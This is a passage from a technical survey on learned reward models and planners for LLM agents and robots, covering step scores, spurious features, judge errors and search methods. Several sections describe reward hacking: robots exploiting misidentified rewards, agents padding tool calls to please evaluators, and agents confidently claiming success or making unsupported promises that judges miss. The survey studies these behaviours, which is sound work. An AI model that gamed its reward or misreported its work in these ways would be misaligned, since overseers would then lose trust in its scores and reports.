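*r* = 0.7 · *R*step + 0.3 · [1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0].

For a failed run, *R*step is the product. A successful run has no incorrect steps to recall, so *R*step is 1 if Scout marks every step as correct and 0 otherwise.

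Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges, including in science runs, which it was not trained on. The researchers also used it for best-of-N, choosing the run it rated most likely to be correct. This solved 90.2% of the 89 terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 78.0% and 75.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing among the same runs, reached 84.3% on Terminal-Bench and 75.8% on SWE-bench.

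The first gain amounts to seven or eight tasks. The second is only 1.2 points when measured against the best single-attempt result, 76.8% by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scout had trained on runs from the same benchmark families, which may have helped. On the unfamiliar science tasks, it raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%. Best-of-N uses only Scout's verdict on the whole run, so these results don't show how much the step labels contributed.

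### Replaying a run with one step changed

Another way to judge a step is to change it and see what happens. *TrajEvolve* (2026) deletes one step from a successful run, replays the remaining actions, and marks the step as necessary if the task then fails. In a household run where the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table, the first four steps, spent searching two drawers, were redundant.

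This test relies on hindsight. The agent didn't know where the knife was, so it had to look somewhere. In a successful booking, the purchase of the $391 ticket would still be valid without the step that opens the fare rules. The test would mark that step as redundant, even though it was the agent's only way of knowing which fare to buy.

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) replaced steps instead of deleting them. They collected 500 successful coding runs and had stronger and weaker LLMs propose five actions at each step. After removing near-duplicates, they replayed each action from the same state and recorded the immediate result. GPT-5.6 then compared and scored the actions. The shared starting state makes the actions comparable, and this method avoids running each one to the end, but the scores depend on GPT-5.6's judgment of what would happen next. Because the starting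 states come from successful runs, the data also contain few examples of recovering after a run has gone wrong.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 30,000 of these scores. The model scores each action a coding agent proposes, and the agent generates alternatives only when the score is low. An agent based on MiniMax-M2.7 did so at 3.4% of steps. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 75.5% to 77.2%, and its cost rose 9%, not counting the cost of running the small model.

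The gain is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the same small model reached 76.9% without the training. Checking every step with MiniMax-M2.7 itself more than tripled the cost and gave 75.3%. On a harder subset, the success rate of one trained version fell from 72.3% when it checked very few steps to 67.2% when it checked all of them, slightly below the 68.5% without any checking. Zou and colleagues suggest that the model learned from clearly different actions, while a single agent's proposals often differ only slightly. Errors can also build up when step scores guide a whole search.

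### Predicting how an unfinished run will end

A planner may want to know only whether a run is worth continuing. Precog-RM, the predictor that Gill and colleagues tested across different agents, estimates this from a few finished runs of the same task. It converts each run into a list of 128 numbers, then averages the lists of the successful runs and those of the failed runs to get one reference point for each outcome. If a new run lies at distance *d*₊ from the success point and *d*₋ from the failure point, its predicted chance of success is

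*p* = σ(*d*₋ − *d*₊).

A run at distance 1 from the success point and 2 from the failure point has a predicted 73% chance of success. Given two labelled runs of each outcome, Precog-RM did at least as well as the best of the simpler classifiers given eight of each.

One version of the model was trained on runs cut off at random points so that it could judge unfinished runs. It makes a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold. At a threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of the runs on tau2-bench early, and its predictions were correct for 84% of those, saving 20% of all steps. At a threshold of 80%, it saved roughly twice as many steps, but accuracy fell to 74%. On a medical benchmark, its predictions were close to chance, but it also abstained much more often.

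Gill and colleagues used these predictions to shorten reinforcement learning by stopping a run once the prediction's confidence was high enough and using the predicted outcome as the reward. One setting cut computation by 47%, and the trained agent solved 31.9% of new tasks, compared with 35.0% after normal training and 20.8% before any training. A more aggressive setting cut computation by 63%, but the agent solved only 28.3% of new tasks.

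Precog-RM suits training because the same tasks come up repeatedly, but a planner with a new request has no finished runs to compare with. Precog-RM also doesn't use the order of the steps, so it can't identify which step went wrong. On benchmarks absent from its training, it did no better than an untrained version.

### When the agent changes

A step score learned from continued runs describes the agent that continued them. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error that results when another agent uses it into two parts:

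*r* − *q*_new = (*r* − *q*_old) + (*q*_old − *q*_new).

Here *r* is the score, and *q*_old and *q*_new are the two agents' true success rates from that point. More training data can shrink the first part but not the second. If the old agent succeeds 80% of the time from the list of fares and a cheaper replacement succeeds 30% of the time, even a perfect model of the old agent overestimates the replacement's chances by 50 percentage points.

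Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found such overestimates in leading process reward models for mathematics, especially with weaker LLMs and harder problems. They note that this is unsurprising, because the reward model receives no information about which LLM will continue the solution. The error matters most when a planner uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the planner needs 5 attempts if each succeeds 50% of the time, but 14 if each succeeds 20% of the time. If the score is 0.5 but the true success rate is 20%, the planner stops after 5 attempts and has only a 67% chance of at least one success.

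If every score is too high by the same amount, the planner still ranks the options correctly. But changing the agent can also reverse which option is better. Suppose the old agent succeeds 90% of the time from a detailed fare table and 80% from a page that lists only refundable fares, while the new agent succeeds 30% and 70% of the time, respectively. A planner using the old scores would send the new agent to the fare table, where it is less likely to succeed.

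Park and colleagues correct the scores by collecting continued runs from the new LLM and retraining only the reward model's last layer. The reward model then predicts a range for the success rate, and the planner can rely on the lower end. Qiao and colleagues train several reward models and give more weight to the lower scores. This needs no new runs, but it assumes the old agent was stronger. When an agent improves, old scores may be too low, because the agent can now recover from mistakes that used to make it fail.

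Outdated scores can remain useful for a while. In reinforcement learning experiments by Setlur and colleagues, the LLMs being trained soon became stronger than the provers their progress scores were based on, but they kept improving even though the scores were not updated. However, the LLMs belonged to the same model family as the provers and solved the same kind of mathematics problem throughout.

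## How a model can fit its pairs and prefer the wrong plans

Even when every label is correct, the pairs may not contain enough information to determine the score. If two properties of a trace always occur together in the training data, a reward model can fit the pairs equally well by relying on either one. Which one it relies on can change the ranking when a planner compares candidates that have only one of the properties.

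### Two features that always occur together

Suppose that every successful trace in a training set meets the user's goal and ends with a confirmation message, and that every failed trace does neither. Let *g* be 1 if a run meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c* be 1 if it ends with a confirmation message and 0 if it doesn't. A very simple reward model gives each feature a weight:

*R* = *u* · *g* + *v* · *c*.

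Every success then scores *u* + *v* and every failure scores 0, so the gap in every pair is *u* + *v*. The weights (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3) all produce a gap of 3 and a Bradley-Terry loss of −log σ(3) = 0.049. If the held-out pairs are of the same kind, all three also have perfect **held-out accuracy**, the share of pairs kept out of training that a reward model orders correctly.

Now a planner compares two bookings. In one, the agent buys the refundable $391 ticket, but the page times out before a confirmation appears. In the other, the agent buys the non-refundable $362 ticket and receives a confirmation.

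| Weights (goal, confirmation) | Score of the $391 booking | Score of the $362 booking | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | The valid booking |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | A tie |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | The invalid booking |

More pairs of the same kind would not change this, because the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. How training divides that sum depends on the model. If both weights start at 0, each update raises them equally, and they reach (1.5, 1.5) together. But a confirmation message is easier to detect than whether the goal was met, because the message is a stock phrase at the end of the trace, while checking the goal means comparing the fare rules with the request. Suppose the model therefore represents the message three times as strongly, so that *c* is 3 instead of 1 when the message is present. Each update then raises *v* three times as fast as *u*.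 When the gap reaches 3, the message contributes 2.7 and the goal only 0.3, so the planner buys the wrong ticket.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every training comparison, one box is large and red, the other is small and blue, and the person prefers the large one. A reward model can reach zero training error by scoring boxes by colour alone. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it may then score the small red one higher.

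### Pairs that separate the features

A few pairs of a different kind are enough to show whether the model prefers the wrong plans. The table gives the loss on the original pairs and on two new kinds, in which the successful trace still meets the goal and the failed one still doesn't.

| Weights (goal, confirmation) | Original pairs | Both traces end with a confirmation | Only the failed trace does |
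|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.049 | 0.201 | 0.693 |
| (0, 3) | 0.049 | 0.693 | 3.049 |

If, in five of every 100 pairs, only the failed trace ends with a confirmation, the average losses become 0.049, 0.081 and 0.199. Training now pushes the weight toward the goal. The message may keep some weight, because weights of (2, 1) also order every pair correctly. Adding a pair of valid bookings labeled as a tie, one with a confirmation and one without, removes that weight too.

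Developers rarely see such a perfect overlap, but a partial one is enough to make a model prefer the wrong plans. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) separates core features, which determine the preference, from spurious ones, which don't. A model can come to rely on a spurious feature because that feature is more common in preferred examples, or because it varies with a core feature and so shares its predictive power. Both patterns depend on how the developers collected the pairs, so adding more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the reliance. The analysis assumes that the score is a weighted sum of features, as in the example above.

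The remedy is easy here because there are only two features, both named. A real reward model works with thousands of unnamed numbers, so its developers have to guess which properties to separate.

### Accurate scores and failing robots

Tien, He and colleagues made the first systematic study of this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They used simulated robots with known true rewards. To get runs of varying quality, they replaced some of a skilled robot's actions with random ones. They labelled 52,326 pairs of runs by the true reward, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a new robot to maximise the learned score.

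| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success after training on the learned score | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave a higher score to the behaviour of the robot trained on it than to that of the robot trained on the true reward, so bad luck in training the robots does not explain these failures. In the feeding task, the scores were 277 and 124, respectively.

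The feeding robot's mistake resembles the confirmation example. The robot should bring the spoon close to the mouth. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so its distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position shrank together. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed difference, which turns negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot could raise its score by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

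In the reaching task's training data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards. This correlation did little harm to the model's accuracy on ordinary runs. But the new robot could spin its arm far faster than any robot in the data, and at those speeds even a small weight on joint speed produced a very high score.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, from the reward model greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model had learned the wrong relationship between that position and reward. Removing information about the food, which is also relevant, cut the feeding robot's success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

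More data had mixed effects. Going from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6% to 60%, but the reaching robot improved only from 4% to 10% and the scratching robot hardly at all. In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues also alternated between training the robot and retraining the reward model on pairs that included the robot's latest runs. After 50 rounds the held-out error was very low, but the robot still performed poorly, so new pairs don't always fix the problem as easily as in the two-feature example. Given enough pairs, the learned score roughly agreed with the true reward in a simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received directly.

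Training data doesn't determine a single reward model for text either. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data. On other data their scores differed, especially when the LLMs they started from had been pretrained with different random seeds.

### When a small error allows a large loss

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, proved a bound that states what else is necessary besides a small error. They consider developers who optimise an LLM for a score *r* when the true reward is *h*. The regret is how much worse the result is than an LLM optimised for *h* itself, where "worse" counts both the true reward and a penalty for moving away from the original LLM. The bound is

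regret ≤ (β/2) · *C* · Var(*h* − *r*).

β sets how strongly the developers optimise, and Var(*h* − *r*) is the variance of the score's error on the labelled data. An error that is the same for every output doesn't count towards the variance, because it changes no choice. The coverage factor *C* is the largest ratio, for any output, of how often an optimised LLM produces it to how often it occurs in the labelled data. This includes LLMs optimised for *r*, for *h*, or for any blend of the two.

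A small error on the data therefore guarantees a good result only if *C* is not too large. If optimisation makes some output 1,000 times as common as it was in the data, the bound multiplies the measured error by at least 1,000.

The proof has two main conditions. First, anything the original LLM can produce must have some chance of appearing in the labelled data. Second, optimisation must multiply each output's probability by exactly exp(β*r*) and rescale the results to add up to 1, which real training only approximates. Because the bound is an upper limit, a large *C* allows a large loss but doesn't guarantee one.

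A simplified example from the same work shows that the loss can occur. Suppose 1% of an LLM's outputs are bad. Good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the score is 0 for good outputs and +1 for bad ones. The error on a bad output is 2, so the mean squared error over the LLM's original outputs is only 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. With β = 5, optimisation makes each bad output e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely relative to the good ones, which raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 60%.

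Labelling additional ordinary outputs helps little, because a sample of 1,000 would include only about nine of the 50 kinds of bad output. If the developers corrected the scores for those nine, bad outputs would still make up about 55% of the total after optimisation.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound with a similar factor, which grows as the optimised LLM moves away from the reward model's training data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a guarantee for a system that always takes the highest-scoring option, but the guarantee requires data on every option that some plausible reward function would rank first. A pessimistic system, which discounts scores with little data behind them, needs good data only on the best options, but it is harder to build.

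Best-of-N limits this problem if the pairs come from the planner's own agent. A planner that picks from eight independent runs can't produce any given trace more than eight times as often as the agent does. The limit doesn't apply if the pairs come from a different agent.

### Errors in ranking agent traces

Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators on Plan-RewardBench, their set of paired tool-use traces. Some were scalar reward models, which give each trace a number, and the others were LLMs that read both traces and chose one. The best, an LLM called Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. A 70-billion-parameter scalar model reached 69.2%. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic because people also disagree about some of the pairs. Newer LLMs may do better than those tested.

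No evaluator was best at everything. GPT-5 chose the better trace in 85% of the safety pairs but in only 46% of the hardest planning pairs. The scalar models were close to guessing on safety, choosing the better trace in 49% to 59% of pairs. The better safety traces tend to be shorter, so these models evidently did not just prefer shorter traces.

Accuracy was fairly steady for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. The LLMs' accuracy fell most steeply, probably because they had to read two traces at once. But no trace in the set reaches 30,000 tokens, so only the longest pairs can exceed 32,000, and the result may rest on few examples. When length is measured in turns, the scalar models' accuracy fell more than the LLMs'. Between traces of 16–20 turns and those of 31 or more, it fell from 65% to 52% for the scalar models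 and from 72% to 66% for the LLMs.

Wang and colleagues also found several recurring mistakes in the evaluators' judgments. In tasks where no tool was useful, evaluators often preferred an agent that called tools anyway. For example, if a user asks what "refundable" means, an evaluator might prefer an agent that runs three fare searches before explaining the term over one that gives the same explanation immediately. Wang and colleagues think the evaluators have learned to equate more tool use with more help. This rule works for most requests, since an agent can't book a flight without using the site, but an agent could exploit it by adding irrelevant calls.

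Weaker evaluators also overlooked changed instructions. If a user asks for a flight on 12 March and later switches to 13 March, an agent that completes the original booking has failed. The evaluators tended to reward such plans anyway. Most of the trace looks like a success, and only one message in the middle makes it a failure.

When a tool call fails, a good agent finds out why and changes something. If a payment page rejects a date because of its format, the agent should enter it in another format. Evaluators often gave credit for any retry, even one that submitted the same thing again. Retrying often goes with recovering from an error, so a model can learn to reward the retry without checking what the agent changed.

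In each of these cases, the reward model seems to have favored a visible sign of good work over the work itself, as with the confirmation message. The analysis is qualitative, though, and doesn't measure how often each mistake occurs or test its cause by changing one feature at a time.

### Screens and stories

An agent that uses a computer through its screen leaves a series of screenshots and a text record of its reasoning and actions. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well vision-language models judge such runs and which of the two records they depend on.

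The researchers collected 1,019 runs by agents from four LLM families, on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents succeeded in 43% of the runs. The researchers then asked 27 models to judge each run, usually showing them the full text and the last five screenshots. They also selected 284 hard runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. About 70% of these were failures, many of which read like completed tasks.

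| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Hard successes approved | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88% | 60% | 81% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 39% | 91% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69% | 31% | 99% | 1.5% |

On the hard runs, the best judge was only as accurate as one that calls every run a failure. Such a judge would approve no successes, so its average accuracy over the two kinds of run would be just 50%. The 27 judges averaged 52%. Across all runs, they wrongly accepted failures about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes, and two-thirds of their errors were approvals of unfinished tasks.

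Sun and colleagues changed the input one part at a time to find out what the verdicts depended on. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Showing a different selection of screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a percentage point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, no more than repeating the same judgment with some randomness did. They conclude that judges rely far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, which makes a confident false claim of success hard to catch.

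The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. Removing the reasoning while keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so most of the useful text was a record of what the agent did, which is better evidence than its opinion of the result. Every version also included between one and sixteen screenshots. Since accuracy fell without the text, the text must help more often than it misleads. A more direct test would change only the agent's closing claim and check whether the verdict changes.

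*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) ran a test of this kind on a simulated customer-support desk. A program produced correct runs, then made copies with one fault inserted in each. In one type of fault, the agent's last message contained a promise that nothing in the run supported. A 14-billion-parameter LLM, told to check every step, flagged only 9 of 50 such runs. It caught all 200 faults in the agent's actions that left the message unchanged, such as a refund without an eligibility check, and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. The test used one small model in an artificial setting, but it shows that a judge can check an agent's actions carefully and still miss a false statement.

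Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter judge on nearly 100,000 verdicts that strong models agreed on. The share of hard failures it caught rose from 14% to 58%, while the share of hard successes it approved fell from 98% to 66%. Much of the change is therefore a stricter threshold, which is useful for filtering training data but doesn't help a planner rank its candidates.

Judges overlook requirements even without an agent's account. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, asked people to write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair produced two hard negatives, competent recordings that fail only because they don't match the request. In one 115-step recording, a logo contains a pentagon instead of the requested triangle, and everything after that goes smoothly.

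On the harder part of this set, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording was the best judge. It rejected 90% of the mismatched recordings but approved only 72% of the valid ones. Qwen 3.6 35B, given the whole recording at once, approved 95% of the valid recordings but rejected only 44% of the mismatched ones.

### What fixed traces cannot show

All of these tests have the judge score existing traces. A planner's candidates reach the user only if the reward model scores them highly, so the errors that matter most are those that rank a bad candidate first, and average accuracy does not measure how often that happens.

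Two reward models can have the same test accuracy, ordering 70% of pairs correctly, but make different kinds of mistakes. One might make its mistakes at random, while the other is wrong only when the failed trace contains needless tool calls, which it always prefers to a success. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being such a failure, at least one will appear among eight candidates 57% of the time, and the second model will then pick a failure.

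In the tests of computer use, the judge also gives a verdict on only one run at a time, so the results don't show whether it would score the better of two runs higher. A judge that approves nearly everything might still do so, and a strict judge might not. The results can also make a reward model look worse than it would be in use, because the test designers chose many of the failures for being hard to detect, and an ordinary agent's failures may be more obvious.

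Wang and colleagues checked whether their rankings carry over to a simple planner by having several evaluators choose among four runs by the same agent on BFCL, a test of tool use. The agent scored 48.7 with its first run. Using Qwen-Plus to choose raised this to 55.1, and a perfect choice would have reached 61.5. Using an LLM that had ordered only 51% of the Plan-RewardBench pairs correctly gave 49.4, about the same as choosing at random. Accuracy on fixed pairs was therefore informative about how well an evaluator chose runs in this test, where there were only four candidates and the agent had not trained against any of the evaluators.

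## How a planner uses the score

A score affects what an agent does only through the planner that uses it. Some planners compute the score once for each finished run, while others compute it thousands of times before a single action. A scoring error that is harmless in one planner can ruin the plan in another.

### Choosing among finished runs

In best-of-N, the planner scores each run after it has ended and picks the one with the highest score, as Rahman and colleagues did with Scout. An error in the scores matters only if it changes which run ranks first. Confusing the third-best run with the fourth-best has no effect on the choice, but if the reward model ranks a failure first, the planner loses what the best run achieved.

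*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) compares this with a quicker method, in which the planner goes through the runs in order and stops at the first one that the reward model predicts is a success. However, one false approval ends the search. For example, if 40% of runs are valid and the reward model approves 90% of valid runs and 20% of invalid ones, the first approved run has a 75% chance of being valid, regardless of how many runs remain.

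Reflexion, the ARMAP planner that retries a task until a score passes a threshold, is also vulnerable to overrated failures. After a poor attempt, the agent writes notes on what went wrong and uses them when it tries again. If a failed attempt scores above the threshold, the agent stops retrying before it has succeeded.

When a reward model scores single steps, the planner has to combine those scores before it can rank whole runs. *SCI-PRM* (2026) adds them up and subtracts a fixed penalty per step, so that a run doesn't gain points just by being long. For example, without the penalty, ten steps that score 0.8 each total 8.0 and six steps that score 0.9 each total 5.4, so the longer run ranks first. With a penalty of 0.7 per step, the totals are 1.0 and 1.2, and the shorter run ranks first.

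Using a learned reward model to choose among plans may capture only a little of the available gain. In *DriveReward* (2026), always choosing the best of four driving plans would have improved the result by 3.0%, but choosing with the learned reward model improved it by 0.22%.

### Choosing at every step

A planner can also choose among possible actions before executing one. Bhandari and colleagues had an agent propose several actions at each turn and a second LLM pick the one to execute. This works even when there is only one environment, such as a live booking site. The planner can't undo an irreversible action, but it can still respond to a bad choice at the next turn.

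Success on terminal tasks rose by 5–10% with four or eight proposals per turn but hardly changed with two. The selectors were ordinary LLMs, not trained reward models. They were better at the tasks than the agents they guided, so they may have contributed knowledge that the agents lacked.

Bhandari and colleagues also prove when such a planner is at least as good as the agent alone. The actions it chooses must do no worse, on average, than the agent's usual ones across the situations the planner actually reaches. The planner can therefore make a few bad choices if better ones make up for them.

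**Beam search** keeps several unfinished traces instead of one. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, describe it with two settings, *W*₁ and *W*₂:

1. The agent proposes *W*₁ × *W*₂ first actions.
2. The reward model scores the trace that each action produces.
3. The planner keeps the *W*₁ traces with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. The agent proposes *W*₂ next actions for each kept trace, and the planner repeats steps 2 to 4 until every kept trace has ended.

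With both settings at 5, beam search needs 250 scores for a ten-step task, compared with five for best-of-5. The planner also needs a separate copy of the environment for each trace, or a way to restore earlier states. Beam search never returns to a trace it has dropped, so a scoring error can permanently eliminate a good one. For example, if the reward model underrates a booking run while the agent is still reading the fare rules, the planner may discard the run before the agent reaches the right ticket.

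### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can return to a neglected option. It builds a tree in which each node is a situation and each branch an action, and repeats four phases until its budget runs out:

1. **Selection.** The planner starts at the root and moves down the tree, balancing high values against few visits.
2. **Expansion.** At the edge of the tree (a "leaf"), it adds one or more new actions.
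3. **Evaluation.** It estimates the value of the new situation. The classic method plays on to the end, but *GLIDE* (2026) notes that recent LLM systems sometimes use a learned value instead.
4. **Backpropagation.** It updates the values and visit counts of the nodes on the path back to the root.

For selection, Xia and colleagues use a common rule, which picks the child node with the highest

*V* + *c* · √(log *N*_parent / (1 + *N*_child)),

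where *V* is the child's value, the *N*s count visits, and *c* sets how much the planner explores. Suppose the parent has 10 visits and *c* is 0.5. One child has a value of 0.6 after seven visits, and another has 0.5 after two. The formula gives 0.87 and 0.94, so the planner tries the second one next, despite its lower value.

How much a scoring error affects the planner's choice depends on how the planner combines the scores below a node. Suppose an action leads to ten leaves that are each worth 0.5, but the reward model scores one of them 0.9 and the rest correctly. The average score is 0.54 and the maximum is 0.9. If another action is correctly valued at 0.6, a planner that averages will choose that better action, while one that takes the maximum will choose the overrated one.

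Chen and colleagues use the maximum in ARMAP, so later scores can never lower the value of an overrated branch. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the maximum for tasks with a reliable pass-or-fail check, such as software tests, and the average where values are noisy. By that advice, a planner should usually average learned scores. But averaging undervalues an action that leads to nine bad continuations and one excellent one, because the planner could choose the excellent one.

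### Averaging many action sequences

Robots move continuously, so their planners often blend candidates instead of picking one. The standard method is model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested it with scores trained on preference pairs. In their main setup, the planner does the following before each action:

1. It takes the next 20 actions that an agent trained on the recorded data would perform, and adds random noise to make 256 different sequences.
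2. It runs each sequence in a simulator. (Other planners, such as the one in *WestWorld* (2026), use a learned model of how the robot and its surroundings respond.)
3. It adds up the reward model's step scores to get a total *Ĵ* for each sequence.
4. It gives each sequence a weight proportional to exp(*Ĵ*/λ), averages the sequences with these weights, and executes the first action of the result.

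The temperature λ sets how strongly the planner favours high scores. For three sequences with totals of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 10 gives weights of 37%, 33% and 30%, which is close to ignoring the score. A temperature of 1 gives 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the first sequence, and the method becomes best-of-N over plans.

The planner computes 5,120 step scores for every action, or about 770,000 in a 150-step attempt to open a drawer. Errors in these scores harm the plan only if they differ between action sequences. Overrating one sequence by one point multiplies its weight relative to the others by 2.7 at a temperature of 1, and by about 22,000 at 0.1. The planner executes only one action before planning again, so each mistake commits it to only that action. But the reward model doesn't change between steps, so the planner may well repeat the mistake.

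Averaging can produce a bad plan even when the score is perfect. If one good plan passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may run into it. Bakshi and Bose found this problem to be small in their tasks, and the random noise was a bigger one. In the drawer task, the trained agent earned 898 points without planning, but averaging its noisy sequences with equal weights earned 852. Planning with the true reward earned 1,090, so a good enough score more than made up for the noise. With learned scores, low temperatures often reduced the true reward.

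### Training the agent instead

The planners above use the score without changing the agent's parameters. Developers can instead use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, which does change them. Wei and colleagues describe the score in search as a temporary signal for one problem, and the reward in reinforcement learning as a source of lasting changes in behaviour.

*SeekJudge* (2026) trains computer-use agents this way. The agent attempts each goal eight times, and each run gets a reward *R* based on learned scores. Training then makes the actions in a run more or less likely according to

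(*R* − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation).

If the reward model overrates runs that skip the fare rules, an agent trained on its scores learns to skip them and keeps doing so on later tasks, even when no score is computed. Replacing the reward model fixes a planner immediately, but a trained agent has to be retrained. The trained agent needs only one run per task, though.

Some systems use a learned reward for training as well as for planning or selection. The reward model in *SCI-PRM* can select among runs or train the agent. In *UBP2* (2026), a reward learned from preferences guides a planner at first and also trains an agent that later takes over from the planner.

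**Direct preference optimisation** (DPO) trains the agent on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of maximising a reward while staying close to a reference LLM. The LLM that does this best has probabilities π proportional to π_ref · exp(*r*/β), where π_ref is the reference's probability, *r* is the reward, and β sets how closely to stay. Rearranged, the formula gives the reward as β log(π/π_ref), plus a constant for the task that cancels within a pair. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

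*L* = −log σ(β log[π(*h*⁺)/π_ref(*h*⁺)] − β log[π(*h*⁻)/π_ref(*h*⁻)]).

Training therefore raises the probability of the preferred trace relative to the rejected one.

### What planning added in ARMAP

Chen and colleagues combined their reward model with three planners and four agents. The table gives average scores over WebShop, ScienceWorld and the Game of 24. "Greedy" means a single run in which the LLM always writes its most probable output.

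| Agent | Greedy | Reflexion | Best-of-N | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 37.5 | 43.5 | 46.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama 8B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.5 | 25.6 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| Phi 3.8B | 17.5 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 30.0 |

Every planner beat greedy choice on average. Chen and colleagues report larger gains for weaker agents, which they attribute to weak agents having more bad runs that a reward model can help them avoid. But the pattern was inconsistent with tree search, where Phi gained 12.5 points, Llama 70B 11.8, and Llama 8B only 3.7.

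Tree search was best on average for three of the four agents. One advantage in WebShop is that it can go back and search again when the results contain no suitable product. For Llama 8B, best-of-N did better in both ScienceWorld and the Game of 24. Llama 70B's gains also varied widely between tasks. Tree search raised its score from 50.4 to 66.8 in WebShop and from 6 to 24 in the Game of 24, but by only about one point in ScienceWorld.

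The gains depend on the reward model. Chen and colleagues also trained one from a different vision-language model, LLaVA-13B. Using this model to select among Llama 70B's runs on familiar ScienceWorld tasks gave a score of 44.3, below the 57.2 from greedy choice. A reward model of the same size based on VILA-13B raised the score to 61.2.

### Changing the score to change the choice

A planner follows a new preference as soon as its developers change the score. Chen and colleagues showed this in WebShop by subtracting the product's price from the reward model's output, without changing the agent (Llama 70B) or the reward model.

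| Planner and score | Average price | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, *R* | $97.9 | 66.8 |
| Tree search, *R* − price | $69.0 | 62.4 |
| Best-of-N, *R* | $102.2 | 62.0 |
| Best-of-N, *R* − price | $65.5 | 57.5 |

With tree search, subtracting the price from the score lowered the average price by 30%, and the products matched the requests slightly less well. Subtracting the number of actions instead shortened the runs from 4.5 actions to 4.0 and lowered the task score by 1.3 points.

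The weight on price matters because a score trained on pairs has no natural unit. Suppose the reward model again gives the refundable $391 ticket 2.0 and the non-refundable $362 ticket 0.5. The tickets differ by 1.5 points and $29, so a penalty of more than about 0.05 points per dollar makes the planner buy the non-refundable one. At one point per dollar, the price difference would count for 29 points, far more than the difference in score. A safer design is to enforce the refund condition separately and use price only to choose among tickets that meet it.

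### AgentRM

ARMAP trains a separate reward model for each kind of task. Xia and colleagues wanted one that would also work on unfamiliar tasks. They compared three kinds, all based on Llama 3 8B:

- **Explicit.** They first trained an agent on a quarter of a collection of expert runs. The agent then explored the remaining tasks by tree search, with 40 iterations per task according to Xia and colleagues. Continued runs supplied the environment's own rewards, and the search averaged these to give each situation a value. The reward model learned to predict the values.
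- **Implicit.** They sampled 16 complete runs per task and trained an LLM so that β log(π/π_ref), the same quantity as in DPO, matched each run's final reward. The same formula applied to a single action then gives a step score, with no step labels.
- **Prompted judge.** They asked an LLM to pick the best run, without any training.

The training tasks came from WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, a household simulation. The tests added six unfamiliar environments: simulated rooms, text adventures, PDDL puzzles, a maze and two sets of software tools.

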